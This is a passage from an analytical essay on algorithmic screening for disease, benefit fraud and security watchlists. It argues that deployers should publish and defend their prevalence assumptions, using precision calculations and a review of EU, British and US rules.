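Even FH has no fully decisive test. According to *Applying implementation science to improve care for familial hypercholesterolemia*, only 18% to 36% of people flagged by earlier record searches met the clinical criteria when doctors evaluated them, and 25% to 68% had a known risk variant, depending on the study. A positive genetic test is strong evidence, but a negative one doesn't rule FH out, so the precision of a record search depends on which standard the clinic uses.

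### When a correct flag does harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have caused the patient any trouble. In South Korea, widespread ultrasound screening helped raise diagnoses of thyroid cancer about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from it barely changed. Most of these patients had surgery. Because most of them did have cancer cells, a model that found them would have had high precision.

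A random audit would count harmless cancers as cases too, so it wouldn't expose overdiagnosis. A more thorough search would find more of these cancers, which would raise the measured prevalence and make the model look better. To measure overdiagnosis, researchers have to follow screened and unscreened people for years and compare how many become seriously ill or die.

FH carries less of this risk because treatment is relatively safe and the disease is dangerous. Myers and colleagues cite evidence that, without treatment, 25% of women and 50% of men with FH develop early cardiovascular disease. The others don't, but they may still take medication for decades. Alzheimer's is a harder case because some people have the brain changes of the disease but die of something else before they develop dementia, and a correct early flag could bring them years of worry.

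### What medicine asks before it screens a population

In 1968, James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten criteria for screening in a report for the World Health Organization, and health authorities still use versions of them. The disease must be an important problem with a recognizable early stage, and doctors must understand how it develops. There must be a suitable test that people find acceptable, an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost must be reasonable, and screening must continue over time.

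The table applies the most demanding of these criteria to the three uses of screening:

| Criterion | FH | Fraud | Watchlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known course from early signs to harm | Well understood | Partly understood | Poorly understood; most people who resemble militants never attack anyone |
| Suitable test and diagnosis | Cholesterol and genetic tests, with some unclear cases | Audits find overpayments but may not prove intent | An investigation may never clear an innocent person |
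| Acceptable to those tested | Patients can decline | Claimants usually can't decline without losing money | People often don't know they have been screened |
| Agreed policy on whom to treat | Several sets of criteria | Laws define fraud, but training labels often include mistakes | Definitions vary between agencies and change over time |
| Accepted treatment | Drugs that help the patient | Early correction can prevent a large debt | Usually nothing that helps the person flagged |

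Fraud agencies could meet most of these criteria. They can audit claims at random to see how well a model works, separate fraud from error in their labels, and request documents as the first step after a flag. A security agency could adopt a fixed definition and review its list regularly. It would have much more trouble showing that its test is suitable, and it can't ask people's permission without warning those it is looking for.

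Modern versions of the criteria are stricter. Britain's National Screening Committee wants evidence from randomized trials that a program reduces illness or death, and that its benefits outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis. FIND FH hasn't met that standard because its follow-ups counted diagnoses, not heart attacks prevented. A benefits agency could run such a trial by randomly choosing which offices use a model, then comparing offices with and without it on money saved and harm to honest claimants. Terrorist attacks are so rare that a trial of screening for terrorism would be unlikely to detect any effect.

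Medical screening also assumes that the person who risks a false alarm is the one who might benefit from the test. A patient may accept an unnecessary blood test for the chance of avoiding a heart attack. An innocent person on a watchlist gets no comparable benefit from being investigated, only the same small share of public safety as everyone else.

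## What a deployer should state and defend about prevalence

FIND FH's developers published the prevalence they had assumed, one in 71, so anyone who thinks one in 250 is more realistic can recalculate the precision. For SKYNET and Lavender, outsiders have to guess how many couriers or militants there were to find. The argument that every deployer should state such a figure has four premises. (A deployer is the organization that uses a system, which may have bought it from a separate developer.)

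1. The share of flags that are right depends on the prevalence.
2. PU data don't determine the prevalence, so someone has to measure it or assume it.
3. Wrong flags burden people who can't see that assumption.
4. An organization that burdens people on the basis of an assumption should state it and defend it.

The first premise is Bayes' theorem, and Jain and colleagues accordingly treat the prevalence as a required input for calculating precision.

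The second is true of the data alone, but a deployer can get around it by auditing a random sample of the people it flags. It usually can't do this until it has started flagging people, so the decision to start depends on an assumption about how many cases there are, even if nobody has written it down.

As for the third premise, a benefit claimant under investigation can dispute the facts in her own file. But she cannot tell whether 60% or 96% of the people flagged with her are innocent, and people on a watchlist may not know they are on it.

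The fourth premise is a moral claim that someone could reject, since agencies routinely act on unpublished assumptions, for example when they decide which streets to patrol. But here prevalence alone can move precision from 4% to 40%, and the deployer is usually the only party with the access and authority to measure it. Search warrants also offer a precedent, because police have to give a judge their grounds for suspicion before they enter someone's home.

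### When nobody knows the prevalence

A deployer that can't defend a single figure can still give a range. In the invented population, the 400 confirmed cases, the 10,000 flags and the recall of 80% limit the number of cases to between 400 and 12,500. That range is too wide to be much use, but it gives critics specific figures to challenge. An agency that believed there were 12,500 cases would have to explain why it had confirmed only 400.

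An agency that refuses to narrow the range in effect admits that it doesn't know whether 3% or 100% of its flags are right. That uncertainty may be tolerable when a flag leads to a blood test, but not when the flags lead to searches of 10,000 homes.

A more serious problem is that a made-up figure can look authoritative. Deployers have a reason to choose a high prevalence, since it makes the model look better. A random audit could expose the exaggeration for benefit fraud, but often not for terrorism, because an investigation that finds nothing doesn't prove innocence. The objection partly succeeds there, since a published range might be little more than official opinion. Publishing the range would still stop an agency from claiming a precision that the range rules out. For example, if the Israeli military had stated that Gaza had 25,000 militants, it couldn't credibly have claimed that 90%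 of 37,000 flags were right, because that would mean 33,300 militants.

### When the model only ranks people, or a human decides

If an agency is going to carry out 1,000 investigations anyway, under SCAR it can choose the better ranking without knowing the prevalence. In that case, some deployers' defense that their model only ranks people and doesn't accuse anyone is a good one. But it doesn't help an agency decide whether to carry out 1,000 investigations, 10,000 or none. That decision sets the threshold, and the number of innocent people investigated depends on it.

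Being flagged is a burden even when a person reviews each flag. Deployers also point to this review, and the EU's top court relied on such review when it upheld passenger screening in 2022. But the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of examples for applying the EU's AI Act, includes a system that flags benefit applications for a caseworker to check for fraud. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk because a flag can lead to "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal".

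Reviewers also need the prevalence to do their job. Suppose a caseworker finds a discrepancy in someone's bank statements that is five times as common among fraudsters as among honest claimants. What it proves depends on the precision of the flags:

| Prevalence | Chance of fraud when flagged | Chance of fraud after the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 16% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 77% |

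(This assumes that the discrepancy isn't something the model has already used. If it is, it adds less.)

A caseworker who doesn't know which row applies may trust the flag. Human Rights Watch cites research on automation bias in which people kept relying on a system's output even when other information contradicted it. Telling caseworkers that five in six flags are wrong might not eliminate this bias, but it would give them a reason to look for an innocent explanation.

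The objection is strongest where the follow-up is cheap, harmless and nearly conclusive. A hospital that offers a free cholesterol test to flagged patients could reasonably give a rough estimate of prevalence and spend its money on tests instead of audits.

### When disclosure might help offenders

Knowing that 0.2% of claimants commit fraud doesn't help anyone commit it. The features the model uses would be far more useful to a fraudster, but a prevalence statement doesn't need to include them. Britain's guidance for public bodies, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), acknowledges that details of a fraud tool's design or data could help people evade it, but suggests that agencies can usually manage this risk by publishing less technical detail.

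But some parts of a good statement are sensitive. If most confirmed cases come from one region because most investigators work there, fraudsters could use that fact to decide where to move. Publishing a low recall might also encourage people who are weighing the risk of getting caught. An agency could give those parts to an inspector or a court and publish the rest. Even when a public body can't publish anything, the British guidance strongly recommends that it complete a record and keep it internally.

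### When rates for groups could stigmatize them

An overall prevalence can hide large differences. Suppose the invented population's 2,000 cases are split unevenly, with 1,500 in one group of 500,000 people and 500 in another group of the same size. The model has the same recall and false positive rate in both:

| Group | Prevalence | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3% | 1,200 | 4,196 | 22% |
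| Second | 0.1% | 400 | 4,204 | 9% |

An innocent person is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but a reviewer who assumes 16% for everyone will be too suspicious of people in the second group. To correct this, the deployer needs a separate prevalence for each group.

Publishing group prevalences is riskier. If the groups are ethnic or religious, a headline that one has three times the fraud rate of the other will affect honest people who were never flagged. The figure could also be an artifact of where investigators looked. In medicine, the same kind of figure can help the group concerned. The UCLA researchers used separate Alzheimer's prevalences to find cases doctors had missed among African American and Latino patients.

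A deployer should estimate group rates from random audits where it can, use them to check the system, and show them to an overseer. It should publish them only if the benefit to the group is clear. European law may now be less of an obstacle to estimating these rates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to deployers of high-risk systems when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

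### What the statement should contain

A usable statement fits on one page. As an example, suppose the million people in the invented population are benefit claimants and the property is fraud. The agency doesn't know that there are 2,000 cases, but it has audited 3,000 claimants at random and found 6. As in the earlier example, most of its confirmed cases come from one of two equal groups, regions A and B.

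| Item | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of a case | Someone who knowingly gave false information to get a benefit in the past two years; honest mistakes don't count |
| Population and date | All 1,000,000 claimants on January 1 |
| Prevalence | 0.07% to 0.43%, or 700 to 4,300 people |
| Source | The random audit, with a 95% confidence interval; fraud that auditors can't detect would raise the figure |
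| Labeling mechanism | 400 confirmed cases, of which 360 come from region A, where most investigators work |
| Threshold | The 10,000 highest scores |
| Recall | 80% of confirmed cases; probably lower for all cases, because region B has so few confirmed ones |
| Flags at the low end | 560 right, 9,440 wrong (precision 6%) |
| Flags at the high end | 3,440 right, 6,560 wrong (precision 34%) |
| Audit plan | Every year, fully investigate 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged people drawn at random, without telling investigators who was flagged |
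| Revision | Every year, and sooner if audited precision falls outside 6% to 34%, the flag rate at the same cut-off score leaves the range 0.9% to 1.1%, or the legal definition of fraud changes |

A deployer should first define who counts as a positive, because every figure it reports depends on that definition. Human Rights Watch notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". If an agency counted members of these organizations as militants, it could report high prevalence and high precision, and both figures would be correct by its own definition.

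The range is wide because it is based on only 6 cases, but a critic can now challenge specific entries. She might ask why the agency hasn't looked harder in region B, and what happens if recall there is poor. If overall recall were 60%, as in the earlier example, the number of correct flags would fall to between 420 and 2,580, and precision to between 4% and 26%. She could also note that 320 of the correct flags belong to people the agency already knows about. At the low end of the original range, the agency would investigate 9,680 other people to find 240 new cases.

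An agency needs rules for when to revise its prevalence estimate because successful screening lowers prevalence, which makes last year's precision too optimistic an estimate for this year. It should write these rules before it sees any audit results, when it has less reason to set them so loosely that nothing would trigger them.

### How the stakes set the bar

Whether 16% is good enough depends on how much a found case is worth compared with the harm of a wrong flag. Call this ratio R. A screen does more good than harm if R times the number of right flags exceeds the number of wrong ones, which means that precision has to exceed 1 / (1 + R). Combining this with the formula for precision gives the break-even prevalence:

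break-even prevalence = flag rate / (recall × (1 + R))

If the benefit of finding a case is five times the harm of a wrong flag, precision must exceed 1/6, or 16.7%, for the total benefit to outweigh the total harm. In the invented population, this requires a prevalence above 0.01 / (0.8 × 6), or about 0.21%. The true prevalence of 0.2% is slightly too low, because the 1,600 correct flags offset the harm of only 8,000 wrong ones, and there are 8,400.

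Other ratios give very different bars for the same 10,000 flags:

| Value of a found case, in wrong flags | Precision needed | Prevalence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.63% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.14% |

If only new discoveries count, the bar for a ratio of five rises from 0.21% to 0.24%.

The agency's prevalence range of 0.07% to 0.43% includes values below the 0.21% the screen needs to be worthwhile, so it can't show that the screen is worthwhile. Auditing 300 flagged people would only narrow precision to between about 12% and 20%, a range that also includes the 16.7% bar. To distinguish 16% from 16.7% with confidence, investigators would need to audit about 11,500 people, more than the model flags. When the two figures are this close, the decision matters little, because running the screen instead of canceling it changes the balance of benefit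 and harm by the equivalent of only 400 wrong flags.

Raising the threshold makes a much bigger difference. Most of the right flags are near the top of the list, and the last few thousand people on it are nearly all innocent. Under the bell curves from the first section, the best threshold when the ratio is five would flag about 2,300 people. The screen then finds about 1,150 cases instead of 1,600, but wrong flags fall from 8,400 to about 1,180, and the balance goes from a loss of 400 to a gain of about 4,600.

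The stricter screen also breaks even at a prevalence of only about 0.07%, the bottom of the agency's range. An agency unsure of its prevalence can therefore raise the threshold until the screen would be worthwhile even at the low end. It needs only the flag rate and recall at each threshold to do this, but recall measured on a biased list would make the screen look safer than it is.

### Who sets the ratio

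Patients can largely decide for themselves how many wrong flags to accept for each correct one, because they can decline a test. In fraud and security work, the agency usually sets this ratio for everyone, and it gets credit for the cases it finds while other people are harmed by the wrong flags. It can also set the ratio after seeing the results. If a program produces 1,600 correct flags and 8,400 wrong ones, any ratio above 5.25 makes it look worthwhile, so an agency that then chooses 6 has given little evidence that the program is worthwhile.

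A legislature or an independent board would be a better choice, provided it fixes the ratio before the audit and hears from people who have been investigated. Those people may know of harms that officials overlook, such as paying rent late after a benefit is suspended. Officials may know how much damage a fraud ring does before anyone catches it.

A single ratio also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. People's features change slowly, so a model that wrongly flags someone this year will probably flag the same person next year. An honest claimant with irregular income could face an investigation every year while most claimants never face one. Ten investigations of one person are likely to do more harm than one investigation each of ten people, but the formula gives both the same weight. A deployer could reduce repeat investigations by excluding people it has recently cleared unless it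 has new evidence.

For the gravest harms, weighing totals may be the wrong approach. At a ratio of five, the formula would justify imprisoning 8,000 innocent people to catch 2,000 offenders. Most people would reject that, even if they accepted that each offender's crimes do more harm than one wrongful imprisonment. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we treat this as a ratio, it gives the last row of the table, where precision has to exceed 91%.

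Every justice system convicts some innocent people, so every society accepts some rate of exchange, as a defender of the formula could point out. But courts require evidence about the individual and don't convict someone because 91% of a group he belongs to is guilty. The laws of war likewise require attackers to presume that someone is a civilian in case of doubt. On this view, the break-even calculation suits burdens that are mild and that an agency can undo or compensate, such as a letter asking for documents. A flag shouldn't be sufficient grounds for imprisonment or an attack at any prevalence, though a prevalence statement is still useful in those cases because it shows how far a flag is from proof.

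### What the EU's AI Act requires

None of the main general rules in the EU, Britain or the United States requires a deployer to state the prevalence in the population it screens.

The AI Act places most of its accuracy duties on the provider, the organization that develops a system or has it developed. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. *Article 13* requires the instructions to also cover foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups.

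Neither article prescribes a metric. A provider could declare only an AUC of 0.99, and a deployer couldn't work out from that how many wrong flags to expect. If the provider declared precision instead, a lower prevalence would arguably be one of the circumstances it had to disclose. But a company that sells the same model to twenty agencies can't know the prevalence in each of their populations. Only the deployers can find that out, and these two articles don't require them to.

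Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers (public bodies and certain companies) to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, including who it will affect and how it could harm them. The expected number of wrong flags would fit well in this assessment, but the article doesn't require it.

These rules don't yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring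 accuracy, so a future standard could still require providers to give precision at several prevalences.

The Act also covers the three uses of screening unevenly:

- **Fraud:** Systems that flag benefit applications are high-risk. But the Commission's examples exclude health insurers' claims management from the insurance category, and the copy of Annex III on artificialintelligenceact.eu excepts systems for detecting financial fraud from the category on credit scoring.
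- **Security:** The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* counts a police system that flags people's online posts for possible extremist affiliation as high-risk. A system that looks for money laundering or terrorist financing in transactions alone is not, unless it also builds profiles of individuals.
- **Disease:** A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the category for public benefits, as long as nobody uses it to decide who gets access. It could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device.

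The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an EU country's equivalent of SKYNET or Lavender. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies the military exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law governs defense. That law requires feasible precautions against harming civilians, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or require armies to publish their error rates. National security is also hard to separate from public security in practice, as Verfassungsblog notes. An agency could therefore avoid the accuracy rules by classifying a watchlist model as national security, although police using a very similar model would have to follow them.

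### Britain, the United States and medicine

Britain's transparency standard comes closer in one respect, because it applies to the public body that uses the tool. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government departments to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, including tools that only score or triage cases. A benefit fraud model at the Department for Work and Pensions would normally qualify. According to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, departments and other bodies had published 125 records by April 2026.

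The record has a field for model performance, but the guidance leaves the choice of metrics to each body and suggests precision, recall and F1 scores. Another field covers how often officials use the tool. A department could report a precision of 80% from test data in which half the people were cases, next to the number of claimants it screens, and readers could not tell how precise the tool is among those claimants. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a revised template that separates the data used to develop a model from the data it runs on. Adding the share of cases in each dataset would show readers how much prevalence differs between them.

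Enforcement is fairly light. Departments seeking approval for certain technology spending must explain how they are meeting the standard, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" won't lead to automatic rejection. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, which include MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, don't have to publish records. Other bodies can withhold details on grounds such as national security.

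In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum didn't require a prevalence figure or cover national security systems. AI counted as high-impact only if its output was a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency could argue that a flag leading only to a human investigation doesn't meet that definition, whereas the European Commission treats the flag itself as influential enough.

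An older American law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, comes closer to requiring a prevalence statement. When agencies compare databases to check people's benefits, they must put the anticipated results in writing, with a specific estimate of any savings, and must generally verify a match before they cut someone's benefits. To estimate savings, an agency needs some idea of how many matches will be right, but it can make the estimate without counting the honest people it will investigate. The law was also written for comparing records, so it may not cover a model that scores people.

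Medical research has stricter reporting guidelines, enforced mainly by journals. Under STARD 2015, which covers studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should report a table of test results against true disease status. Under TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024 for prediction models, they should report how many participants had the outcome. Readers can calculate the share of cases in the study from either, and then work out the precision at another prevalence. Neither guideline requires researchers to estimate the prevalence in the population where doctors will eventually use the test, even though that prevalence may be very different from the study's.

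When the US Food and Drug Administration published the performance of authorized COVID-19 antibody tests, it listed each test's precision at an assumed prevalence of 5%. At that prevalence, a test with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have had a precision of 49%. For someone with a positive result, precision is much more informative than either error rate. In a town where only 1% of people had been infected, the same test's precision would have been 15%. A benefits agency could likewise publish its model's precision at the low and high ends of its prevalence range.
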